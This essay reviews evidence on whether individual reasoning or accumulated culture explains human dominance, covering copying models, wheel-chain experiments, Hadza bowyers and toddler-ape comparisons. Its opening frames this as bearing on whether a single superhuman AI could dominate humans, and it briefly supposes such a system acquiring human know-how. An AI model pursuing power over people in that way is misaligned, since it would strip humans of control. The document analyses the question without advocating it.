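# Individual Intelligence or Cumulative Culture: What Made Humans Dominant, and What It Implies for a Single Superhuman AI

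## What has to be explained about human dominance?

Humans live in a wider range of habitats than any other land vertebrate, from rainforest to Arctic coast, and have remade much of the land they live on. A species' power to live in many habitats, displace rivals and reshape its environment is called ecological dominance. Researchers who study human evolution agree that no other animal comes close to *Homo sapiens* in this power, but they disagree about where it came from. One school credits individual reasoning, which lets people work out how a new place functions and improvise ways to live in it. Another credits the knowledge, tools and institutions that populations have built up over many generations, largely by copying, and that no single person could have worked out.

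The disagreement bears on arguments about superhuman AI, meaning a system better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who fear such a system often argue by analogy: humans are cleverer than chimpanzees, chimpanzees now survive where humans let them, and a machine cleverer than humans would put humans in the same position. The analogy works best if individual cleverness made humans dominant. If humans instead became dominant through inherited know-how spread across millions of people, a single very clever mind would start without that advantage, unless it could acquire human know-how or quickly build up its own.

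### The spread and its scale

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), the main statement of the cultural side, outlines the human expansion. Behaviorally modern people were living in Africa by 70,000 years ago and left it between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago. They reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the latitude of Moscow by 40,000, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and nearly the southern tip of South America by 13,000. By 5,000 years ago they occupied virtually every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands of Oceania. These dates are as of 2011, and archaeologists still argue over several of them, but moving one or two would not change the overall pattern much.

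The people who spread into northern Eurasia started as tropical foragers. The steppe was treeless and poor in edible plants, and winter temperatures stayed around −20 °C for months. Living there required tailored clothing, solid shelters, fire, lamps and knowledge of unfamiliar game. Boyd and colleagues hold that local genetic change played only a small part. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who defends the rival account, agrees in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010). He argues that a stocky build may have helped the Inuit, but that parkas, kayaks and harpoons helped much more.

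The total weight of living animals is a rough measure of how other species have fared. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that in the 1850s all wild mammals together weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). The same report says that African elephants alone weighed about as much in 1850 as all wild land mammals do today. The historical figures are uncertain. The science magazine Nautilus reports that the team assumed no change since 1850 for land species without records, which probably hides some losses.

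The same laboratory multiplied the biomass of each group of animals by the distance it travels in a year. The Weizmann Institute of Science reports that, on this measure, people move 40 times as much as all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods combined, and six times as much counting only walking. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives an uncertainty of about threefold for wild land animals, so the gap is larger than the uncertainty. Ellis and colleagues, cited by Our World in Data, found that by 2000 people had turned 55 percent of the Earth's ice-free land into cropland, pasture and cities.

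These developments happened at very different times. Humans spread over most of the globe as foragers. Their takeover of mammal biomass required farming, and most of the growth in human and livestock weight came after 1850. An explanation of human dominance has to cover both, and one that fits foragers might not fit farmers and engineers. Foragers are the cleaner test because they had no writing, states or science. Most of the argument between the two schools has been about them.

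### The timing puzzle

Brain growth followed a very different timeline from all this. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, describe human brain size as rising fairly steadily through the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 12,000 years ago. Farming came to dominate the Earth only in the warmer epoch since. *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*, an article on diseases that pass from animals to people, notes that the species is about 300,000 years old and took only about two centuries to grow from one billion people to eight. The first people to land in Australia already had brains of modern size, as did their descendants and relatives elsewhere during the tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, built cities or ran experiments.

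Archaeologists debate a version of this puzzle within prehistory. *From hominins to humans* (Sterelny, 2011) discusses the "major time-lag" between the first anatomically modern humans and the first signs of modern behavior. An older answer was that the mind changed late. *The Prehistory of the Mind* recounts this view, on which the tools of *Homo sapiens* differed little from those of Neanderthals until the Upper Paleolithic, the last phase of the Old Stone Age, when ornaments, musical instruments and then cave art appeared. A late mental change would shorten the delay but still leave a very long gap before farming.

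Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, reasoned that natural selection should have given foragers a brain only slightly better than an ape's, yet they had one hardly inferior to a philosopher's. He concluded that some higher intelligence had guided human evolution. Pinker answers that foraging already demands hard reasoning about objects, forces, animals and other people, and that people can extend this reasoning by analogy to abstract matters. For example, an inheritance "goes" to an heir much as a messenger goes to a town. This explains reasonably well how a forager's brain could do science, but not why science took so long. Explaining the delay requires considering how knowledge accumulated across many people.

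The delay is therefore evidence against brain size as a sufficient cause. But the cultural explanation must also account for a delay, because human ancestors passed on toolmaking through much of the Pleistocene without developing farming. Richerson and Boyd reply that complex cultural adaptations take many people and considerable time to build, though far less time than genetic ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why cultural change sped up when it did.

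### Learning alone and learning from others

Four terms recur in the dispute. Individual learning is finding something out for oneself by trial, observation or reasoning, as when a tenant discovers that the front door opens if he lifts the handle while pushing. Social learning is any learning that depends at least partly on watching others or being taught by them, as when a child learns from a parent to tie shoelaces. Many animals do both.

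Cumulative culture, which is much rarer, consists of knowledge and practices that people have improved over generations until no individual could invent them in a lifetime. For example, someone working alone for fifty years with iron ore and a rubber tree would not invent the steel tubing, ball bearings and inflatable tires of a bicycle. Richerson and Boyd point out that even paper clips and dinner forks went through several worse versions before the familiar one became standard.

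A practice is causally opaque when it works but its users do not know why. Bakers raised bread with a lump of yesterday's dough for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. A practice can be cumulative without being opaque, since a good mechanic understands how a bicycle works. Much of the disagreement between the schools is about how often the two go together in the practices that people's lives depend on.

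### The cognitive niche

The cognitive niche is the view that humans succeed mainly by reasoning about causes and improvising solutions, with help from language and sharing. The anthropologists Tooby and DeVore coined the term in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling* (1987). They start from the fact that nearly everything an animal eats, except fruit, is part of another organism that would do better uneaten, so plants evolve poisons and prey animals evolve speed or armor. These defenses are genetic and stay fixed over one lifetime. But a person can form a mental model of the situation, work out which actions would achieve the goal, and carry out a sequence that the prey's ancestors never faced. Tooby and DeVore call these "surprise" attacks.

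Humans can invent a new way to attack in an afternoon, while their prey can evolve defenses only over generations. This ability to innovate also gives humans access to thousands of foods, including nuts, buried tubers, bone marrow, and plants that are toxic until cooked or leached. It carries over to new habitats because it does not depend on the cues of any particular one. Tooby and DeVore use it to explain both the human spread into every land habitat and the extinctions that came with it. They suggest that other apes did not evolve the same way because walking upright let hominids carry materials to one place and combine them, and because meat from the open savannah supplied the energy that a large brain needs.

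Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *The Hominid Entry into the Cognitive Niche*, sharpened the idea by distinguishing dedicated from improvisational intelligence. A dedicated intelligence solves one recurring type of problem with machinery that evolved for it, as when a desert ant keeps track of its way home. Improvisational intelligence devises solutions, within a lifetime, to problems that are new to the species. Their example is a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa who tips arrows with poison from a single local species of beetle, toxic only as a larva. No one could have evolved an instinct for that, and the example shows how local and odd useful information can be. It leaves open whether somebody reasoned out the use of the beetle or generations of hunters tried things and copied what worked.

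Pinker cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who watched Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon improvise while smoking armadillos out of their burrows. The hunters find an active burrow by the insects that hover over it, burn crust from old termite nests at the entrance, seal the other exits where smoke comes up, and then listen at the ground and dig. On one hunt, after they had dug several empty holes, a man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others heard the knot, dug above the sound and reached the armadillo on the first try. Pinker adds that earlier generations had handed down part of the method.

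### The cultural niche

The cultural niche is the view that humans succeed mainly because they inherit accumulated solutions that they often do not understand. Boyd and colleagues grant that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding what others think. But they argue that this is not enough to explain human success, because no individual is clever enough to gather all the information needed to survive in even one habitat.

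The Inuit bow is one example of what has to be explained. The Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic had no long, springy wood, only driftwood, horn and antler, so they had to make short bows, which break easily when drawn hard. Their bowyers made the limbs thin from front to back and wide near the middle, curved them backward to store more energy, and lashed a web of sinew along the back to take the tension. People elsewhere glued the sinew on, but probably no glue the Inuit had would hold in the cold and damp. The bow was one item in a kit that also included lamps, snow houses, harpoons and several layers of fitted footwear.

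Boyd and colleagues also argue from comparisons between species. Mental flexibility varies by degrees across mammals: chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys far outdo opossums, yet none of these species has anything like as wide a geographic range as humans. The capacity for cultural learning differs sharply between humans and even their closest relatives, so it is the better candidate for the cause. This argument is only suggestive, because a gradual rise in flexibility could still cross a threshold beyond which a species can live almost anywhere. Tooby and DeVore expected something similar, in which one branch of hominids eventually got far enough into the cognitive niche to outdo the specialists.

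Members of the cultural school disagree about how much credit individuals deserve. Henrich and Muthukrishna give them the least in *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023). They attribute human brilliance to the sharing of information across networks and generations, not to innate brainpower, and argue that natural selection enlarged the brain for learning from others and passing things on. Richerson and Boyd treat individual and social learning as complementary, with individual ingenuity mattering most when an innovation is new and there are few people to copy. Their milder position is easier to defend, because copying alone produces nothing new except by accident or by recombining what already exists.

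### Where the predictions differ

Both schools hold that humans reason better than apes and learn from each other. Barrett and colleagues, citing Richerson and Boyd, even describe a ratchet-like accumulation of knowledge, but they think culture mainly makes information easier to acquire, because many people can use one person's discovery. Boyd and colleagues object, based on mathematical models of social learning, that easy copying alone would not make a population any better adapted. Pinker sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how the human mind evolved.

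The accounts disagree about whether people understand their own tools. If improvisational intelligence produced a technology, someone once understood why it worked, and others could learn the explanation along with the technique. If selective copying produced it, users may not know why a given step is there. Boyd and colleagues point to food taboos in Fiji, which keep pregnant and nursing women from eating marine species that often carry toxins. The women share the same taboos but explain them in different ways, and they pass on little besides the taboos. Richerson and Boyd cite bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over time, so a cook who tried skipping a step would notice nothing wrong.

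Such cases show that opaque practices exist and that lives can depend on them, but not how common they are. The Yanomamö hunter with the vine, by contrast, plainly knew what the knot was for. Even when people today cannot explain a practice, those who started it may have understood it. Someone may once have noticed that people who hurried the leaching fell ill, and later cooks may have kept following the rule without knowing the reason.

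The other difference concerns how intelligent adults would fare in a strange habitat if they had time and every motive to learn, but lacked the local people's knowledge. If human success depends mostly on reasoning, they should be able to reinvent a fair part of what the locals have. If it depends mostly on inherited knowledge, they should fail until someone teaches them. Barrett and colleagues also think that improvisation is worthwhile only when other people supply much of the information, so one castaway's death in the first winter would be weak evidence against their view. The failure of a large, well-equipped party with a couple of years to try would be stronger evidence, and so would a whole people's failure to rebuild tools it remembered having. Boyd and colleagues believe that the historical record contains both kinds of failure.

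## How can culture solve problems that its members cannot?

Copying saves effort. Once one person works out which roots are safe to eat, everyone else can learn the answer by watching. Barrett and colleagues rely on this advantage in their account of culture. But in 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that if copying does nothing except save effort, natural selection will leave a population no better off than it was before anyone copied, a result anthropologists call Rogers' paradox.

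### Why cheap copying is not enough

To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose that the right behavior in some habitat is worth 10 and any other behavior is worth nothing. Working out the right one takes effort that subtracts 4, so people who learn alone always end up with 6. Now suppose there are also a few imitators, who each copy a random member of the previous generation without that effort. While imitators are rare, nearly everyone they copy has worked out the answer, so they get almost 10 and leave more descendants than the learners.

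As imitators spread, more of them copy other imitators. Each chain of copying starts with somebody who learned from the habitat itself, but the longer the chain, the more likely the habitat has changed since then. Imitators are therefore wrong more often as they spread. They stop spreading when they no longer do better than learners, which happens when they are right only 60 percent of the time. Sixty percent of 10 is 6, so everybody now averages 6, the same as before.

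The share of imitators at that point is higher when the habitat changes less often. Let *u* be the chance of a change in each generation, *p* the share of imitators, and *q* the chance that an imitator is right. An imitator is right if the habitat has stayed the same and the person copied was right, so *q* = (1 − *u*) × [(1 − *p*) + *pq*]. With *q* at 0.6 and a one-in-ten chance of change, imitators make up five-sixths of the population. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, they make up more than 98 percent, but the average is still 6.

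Boyd and colleagues compare imitators to students who cheat on a test, and report that the result holds in more realistic models, including ones in which people copy their relatives. They base their objection to Barrett and colleagues on this result. The objection seems right but incomplete, because Barrett and colleagues also describe the build-up of knowledge, which is one of the ways to resolve the paradox.

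### How copying can make everyone better off

Copying raises the average only if it also helps the population produce good behavior in the first place. Boyd and colleagues propose three ways this could happen.

People can learn selectively, working things out when the evidence is clear and copying when it is not. A hunter who happens to see what track a wounded polar bear leaves learns it with almost no effort, but most hunters never have that luck. In the example, suppose that learning alone reduces the payoff by 1 for half the people in each generation and by 7 for the other half. The average reduction is still 4, so a population of solitary learners still averages 6. If the unlucky half copies instead, the lucky half gets 9 each. With a one-in-ten chance of change, the copiers are right about 82 percent of the time and average 8.2. The population averages about 8.6, and nobody could do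 better by switching between learning and copying.

Small improvements can also accumulate. If a bow is already fairly good, about half of all small random changes will make it slightly better, whereas a large random change will nearly always make it worse. Tinkering is therefore much easier than designing from scratch. People can start with the bow their elders ended up with, whereas animals that cannot copy start from the same inherited point in every generation, because each animal's improvements are lost when it dies.

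The last possibility is to copy whoever is doing best. Boyd and colleagues imagine a man whose uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait in the sinew. The nephew copies all three features, although only the plait matters. Copying the two useless features does little harm, and good plaits spread. If he copies the bow of the best bowyer in his camp and the plait of the best hunter in the next one, he may make a better bow than anyone had before without inventing anything.

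These three routes require different amounts of reasoning. Selective learners have to judge how good their evidence is, and tinkerers have to notice whether a change helped, but someone who copies success only has to see who is successful. A defender of the cognitive niche hypothesis could accept the first two routes with little change to their position, so the main dispute is over how much of human technology came from copying success.

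The kayak keel of West Greenland shows how hard it can be to separate individual intelligence from cumulative culture. Inuit hunters threw their harpoons straight over the bow while the kayak was moving fast. When guns arrived, the kayak veered off course before hunters could put down the paddle and aim, so they could shoot only from land or ice. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried to fix this by trailing a line behind the kayak, which did not work. He then fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy, and its fastenings tended to fail.

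Some younger hunters copied him anyway, perhaps because of his standing. They made the plates badly and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline. There the plates kept the kayak straight, and the hunters found that they could shoot from it. Over the next fifty years, a series of small changes produced the modern keel. Boyd and colleagues use the story to illustrate culture, and prestige and luck clearly mattered. But Reimer knew what problem he was trying to solve and borrowed a sensible idea from another kind of boat, and the younger men saw at once that their accident was useful. Reasoning started the process and preserved its results, although nobody had worked out beforehand that the plates should go below the waterline.

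Larger technologies have taken much longer to develop. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich trace the European ship's rudder over more than five hundred years in *The cultural evolution of technology*. Medieval Mediterranean ships steered with huge oars mounted near the stern, one of which was 18 meters long and weighed 11 tonnes. Shipwrights in the Baltic began to hang a rudder from the sternpost instead, on iron hinges probably taken from the doors of castles and cathedrals. On the big Mediterranean ships, the new rudder at first steered less well than the oars because it sat in the turbulent water behind a rounded hull. Builders spent the next few centuries adding masts, straightening the sternpost and streamlining the stern until the rudder worked properly.

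### Why feedback matters

How far tinkering can go depends on what people can notice. A recipe with ten steps and three ways of doing each step has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible versions. If one wrong step ruins the dish and the cook can judge only the finished dish, she may have to try nearly all of them. If she can judge each step separately, she needs at most 30 trials. A bowyer's task is close to this easier case, because he can change one thing, shoot a few arrows and see how far they go.

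The hard version remains hard even for a culture. If a thousand households each tried a new recipe every generation, they would still need about 59 generations to try them all, and somebody would have to recognize the right one. For improvements to build up, a partly right recipe must be better than a wrong one in some way that affects whom people copy. Besides having more people searching, a population can benefit from differences too slight for a cook to detect in her own kitchen. Such a difference might still make one family healthier than its neighbors over twenty years. People who copied that family would then pick up its recipe, along with many habits that had nothing to do with its health.

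### Practices that work without an explanation

Cassava, the bitter manioc of the previous section, is the usual example of causal opacity, and its cooks get almost no feedback on any single step. Henrich argues from this case that people can hand down an effective technique without knowing why it works. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that this can continue while conditions stay the same, but points out that people often have to adapt a technique. If the usual materials run out, only someone who knows what a step is for can look for a substitute. This limits blind copying, especially for a species that kept moving into new habitats.

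Fiji provides better evidence of how an opaque practice spreads. Food taboos there cover the most toxic marine species. Boyd and colleagues report that the taboos do not simply follow the aversions of pregnancy sickness, and that women learn them selectively from other women with high prestige. Few other examples have both a known benefit and a known route of transmission.

Some practices go against people's instinctive reactions. Chili peppers contain a chemical that evolved to keep mammals from eating the fruit, and infants find them painful. Cooks in the Americas still put them in meat dishes, where they probably protected people from food poisoning. People who grow up among chili eaters learn to enjoy the burn. Nobody had to know about microbes for this to work, though a taste for chilies might also have spread for reasons that had little to do with health.

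The Hadza of northern Tanzania are a good test case because researchers could question the toolmakers themselves. Hadza men get most of their meat with bows, and boys start making their own at about the age of three. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bowyers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked how particular changes would affect the bow, such as whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the string sat farther from the inside of the bow. They then compared the answers with what engineers know.

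The bowyers understood only some of the trade-offs. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Boyd, who worked on the study, reads it as evidence that people can evolve a complex tool they only partly understand. Harris adds that some features of the bow did seem to go with causal knowledge, and that the two theories are compatible. Interviews may also miss some of what a craftsman knows, since people can often do things they can't put into words. But if people naturally worked out how their tools function, the older men should have given better answers after decades of making and shooting bows.

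### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment to watch a design improve, which interviews can't show because they take place afterward. They built a wheel with four spokes and a weight that slides along each spoke, then asked 140 students in Lille to make it roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. Each weight had 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible settings. The wheel's speed depends on two things. Weights near the hub make it easier to spin, and a center of mass that starts high and toward the downhill side gives it a better push at the start.

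The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five trials, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds. After the trials, they took a ten-question test in which they had to pick the faster of two wheels. In the chains that passed on only this information, speed on the last trial rose from about 124 meters per hour for the first student to about 146 for the fifth. The best possible speed was about 154. The average test score did not rise. It was 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

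In a second set of chains, the students also wrote down a theory for the next person. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two principles. Students who inherited only the advice to keep the weights near the hub did better on questions about that principle and worse on questions about the center of mass, probably because they had stopped trying lopsided wheels.

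This is close to what Boyd and colleagues would predict. The experiment is good evidence that a design can improve even when understanding does not. But the students began with some understanding. A chain had only 25 trials to explore 20,736 settings, and Derex and colleagues found that the students put the center of mass in useful places much more often than they would have by chance. A chain of people with no understanding might have done much worse.

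### The case for technical reasoning

In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud (2019) center their objection on technical reasoning, which they define as the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects. They argue that people need it to copy a technique as well as to invent one. Someone who has cut a tomato with a knife can predict what a saw will do to a board, and the same ability lets a learner watch a toolmaker and pick out the actions that matter. Osiurak and Reynaud agree with Boyd that no individual could acquire all the information needed to live in a habitat, but they conclude that every individual can acquire each piece of it.

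Some of the evidence comes from the brain. One small area of the left parietal lobe is active when people think about how a tool acts on an object and when they watch someone else use a tool. Patients with damage there have trouble with both familiar and unfamiliar tools. Other evidence comes from chains of ten people who folded paper airplanes or built wire towers. Whether the learners watched or talked, their technical-reasoning skill was a better predictor of a chain's improvement than their skill at reading other minds.

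Osiurak and Reynaud think the wheel experiment by Derex and colleagues tested for full understanding, which nobody should expect. They call the idea that people must fully understand a device to reason about it the "omniscient view" of reasoning. Real physical knowledge is patchy. At six months, infants expect an object to stay up if it touches its support at all, and only later do they consider how much of it rests there. A partly false belief can still lead to better guesses than no belief. This is a fair point about the students, but it makes the theory harder to test. If every search that beats chance counts as technical reasoning, it is hard to think of a successful chain of people that would count against the theory.

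Osiurak's group also suspected that the test was flawed. For each pair of wheels, students could answer that there was no difference, which was always wrong. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the group's account of its own study, explains that students may have assumed each answer would be right about a third of the time, and so lost points on questions they understood. The group built a copy of the wheel in Lyon, removed that answer, wrote longer tests and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with the wheel's speed. In a later study, the group gave participants only partial or degraded information about what earlier people had done. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports that the device and people's understanding of it again improved together.

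A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) reports the same rise in speed, but test scores rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheel. But the written theories improved over the first four people in a chain, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measures the wrong thing, since participants practice building wheels and then are tested on comparing pictures of them.

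That is a serious problem for the original finding that understanding did not improve. But everyone in the Gothenburg study passed on written theories, so we cannot tell from it what would have happened without them. In Lille, the theories had made no clear difference to speed. Högberg and colleagues also doubt that we can learn much about the Pleistocene from any version of the experiment. The participants were educated adults who moved sliders on a screen, and some did not notice at first that there was a real wheel in the room.

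*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, still holds that accumulation requires only selective copying of successful solutions. That may be strictly true, but in every version of the wheel experiment people had some grasp of what they were doing, and in two of the three cities that grasp improved along with the wheel. Most likely, people usually understand part of what they copy, use that understanding to avoid hopeless changes, and depend on inherited settings for the rest. The inherited share is probably larger for real tools, since a bow has many more interacting features than a wheel with four weights. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich themselves listed it as an unsolved problem whether cultural adaptation usually requires people to pass on causal understanding.

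### What copying costs

People who adopt practices they can't evaluate will adopt some bad ones, which Boyd and colleagues accept as a tradeoff of cumulative culture. Someone who trusts common practice over private judgment will pick up any common practice that is not plainly harmful. Experiments in which people pass material along a chain show that a bias too weak to detect in one person can have a strong effect after many retellings, which may be why so many societies have ghost stories. Copying prestigious people can also escalate. Boyd and colleagues suggest that this is how some people come to risk their lives on icy mountains or to give up having children for a religious ideal.

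*Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* describes pregnant women in the Eastern Cape of South Africa who avoid foods such as fish, potatoes and peaches to protect their children. Researchers have established no link between these foods and the harms the women fear. Yet some mothers were sure they had seen the consequences, and blamed a child's ringworm on something they had eaten. These women have much the same grounds for following a useless taboo as women in Fiji have for following a useful one.

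A theory of cultural evolution therefore needs to explain how good practices win out over bad ones. Ellen Clarke and Cecilia Heyes complain in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, their review of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, that Henrich leaves the selection process vague. This is a serious objection, because a theory that can credit selection for every useful custom and blame a bias for every other custom fits everything. A proper account of a custom would identify whom people copied, what they considered success, and whether that kind of success depended on the custom. The Fijian research provides some of this, but the account for cassava is mostly a plausible guess.

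Copying also weakens the incentive to improve anything. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, studied this with a tournament that offered €25,000 in prizes and drew 51 strategies for simulated agents. Each population had 100 agents and 100 possible behaviors, most with low payoffs, and the payoffs shifted at random over time. In each round an agent could use a behavior, discover a new one by trial and error, copy another agent, or refine a behavior it already knew. Only using a behavior earned a payoff, so an agent earned nothing in rounds it spent learning or refining. Agents that earned more had more offspring, which inherited their strategy.

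Refinement greatly benefited the population. After about ten refinements, a behavior yielded more than the best unrefined one, and any agent could copy the improved version. But refining generally did not benefit the agents who did it, because they gave up payoffs while others could copy the result in a single round. This conflict between individual and population benefit is the refinement paradox. The top four entries did refine, but only under restricted conditions. In one successful entry, agents refined only once they were old and had less future payoff to lose. The winning entry's agents stopped refining once they estimated that the behavior around them was already highly refined.

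Once behavior was highly refined, a very simple strategy could invade a population of clever refiners. An agent could copy once and use what it had copied for the rest of its life, because almost anything it copied was good. The same strategy lost out in populations with crude behavior. Miu and colleagues think this may help explain why people copy so trustingly, including the pointless steps in a demonstration. As refinement increased, the variety of behavior collapsed, and whole populations settled on a few practices.

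The copiers in the tournament are free riders, like the imitators in Rogers' model, but they do not lower the average to where it started. This is partly because, when the environment changed in the tournament, a behavior lost or gained basic value but kept all its refinements, whereas in the worked example above a change makes the old behavior worthless. Real tools fall somewhere between the two. A good harpoon still works after the seals move, but it is of little use in a forest. The simulated agents also couldn't combine two behaviors into a new one or share the work of refining, and both abilities probably help keep real cultures inventive. Modern societies have added patents, which Miu and colleagues mention as a way to protect the people who do the refining, though patents also slow the spread of what those people make.

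## How much cleverer are individual humans than other apes?

Chimpanzees live in groups, use tools and learn from each other, but they have never made anything like a kayak. Humans might reason better than chimpanzees, or learn better from one another, or both. Tests on adults can't easily settle this, because an adult human already has a language, a number system and years of learning from other people's discoveries. Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, gives the example of Roman numerals, which Europeans used for 1,500 years even though they make long division very hard. A Roman would look slow at arithmetic next to a modern schoolchild with much the same brain. Psychologists have therefore mostly compared apes with small children, who have had less time to learn from their culture.

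### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The best-known comparison is by Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care center in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it changed places, or telling from a noise where it was. The other six were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze, or working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

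If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues expected them to lead only on the social tasks. Under their cultural intelligence hypothesis, young humans have evolved special skills for absorbing what their group knows, and most other human abilities develop later with the help of those skills. The average percentages of correct responses were as follows.

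| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The totals fit the prediction very well, but the individual tasks fit it less well. About half of the children's social lead over chimpanzees comes from the social learning score, which rests on only three trials per individual. Without that score, the gap falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie on causality is also misleading. The children did clearly better on the three causal tasks that required a judgment before acting. When a noise revealed where the reward was, they were right 85 percent of the time, against 61 percent for the chimpanzees.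 The chimpanzees matched the children's overall causality score because of the fourth task, a single trial in which the subject had to use a stick to get a reward that was out of reach. About three-quarters of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with fewer than a quarter of the children.

Toddlers may therefore already be better than chimpanzees at reasoning about causes they can't see. Herrmann and colleagues themselves suggest that the distinctively human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would fit the cognitive niche hypothesis about as well as the cultural one.

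Another problem is that the children were toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes a statement from the journal Science that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The tie on the physical tasks therefore partly reflects the choice of age, and the children's large lead on the social tasks is more informative. Ten-year-old children would presumably beat the apes at nearly everything, but by then they have both bigger brains and years of instruction, and the test can't separate the effects of the two.

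Humans also designed and ran the tasks, so only the children dealt with their own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that a human partner put apes at a disadvantage, and that the children were shyer than the apes. They concede that a different set of tasks could have given different results.

In *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, Henrich and Tennie describe an experiment that removes part of this objection, because each species watched a demonstrator of its own kind. The results suggest that the gap in copying is real. Two-year-old children copied from the first trial, while the 36 apes, including chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, showed signs of copying only when the researchers pooled repeated trials, and then only on half of the tasks.

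The tie between toddlers and chimpanzees in physical reasoning is weaker evidence, as it shows little about whether they reason equally well. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes how researchers have since given all or part of the same battery to monkeys, lemurs and parrots. Macaques and baboons scored about as well as the great apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports much the same for ravens on a similar set of tasks. Chimpanzees solve problems that monkeys fail to solve, so these tests are probably too coarse to detect many real differences in reasoning.

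### A puzzle box with three stages

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested directly for cumulative learning. They built a box with three stages, each giving a better reward than the last. Pushing a door aside released a piece of carrot, pressing a button let the door slide further and released apple, and turning a dial released grapes. Children got stickers of increasing size instead. Groups worked at the box together, so anyone's discovery could spread.

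After 30 hours with the puzzle box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more had reached the second. In four other groups, a trained female demonstrated the whole solution, but this helped very little. A group of capuchin monkeys had the box for 53 hours, and two reached the second stage. The children, aged three and four, had two and a half hours, and 15 of 35 reached the third stage.

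The chimpanzees wanted the grapes. Many of them poked stalks through the small holes that let the smell out, and they always aimed for the best food available. Dean and colleagues also found no sign that theft, bullying, neglect of low-ranking inventors or contentment with the carrot held the animals back. The children differed from the animals in how they treated each other. They gave each other instructions such as "push that button there" 23 times, handed over stickers they had won 215 times, and copied what they had just seen more often than not. Every child who reached the third stage had copied, received instruction or received gifts. No monkey or chimpanzee taught another or voluntarily gave food away.

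Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity make cumulative culture possible, but they had not tested whether children could open the box alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for at most 20 minutes each. Nine reached the third stage, not significantly fewer than the 15 who did so in groups. Being in a group mainly helped children get started. In groups, 27 children solved at least the first stage, compared with 16 on their own. Reindl and colleagues suspect that company simply made the children keener to try.

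A quarter of preschoolers working alone solved in 20 minutes a task that only one of 33 chimpanzees had solved in 30 hours with companions. Some of that lead probably comes from growing up with toys that have buttons and dials, and an experimenter could tell the children that there were three kinds of stickers to win. Even so, the children also seem to have been better at working things out for themselves, which is another difficulty for the cultural account.

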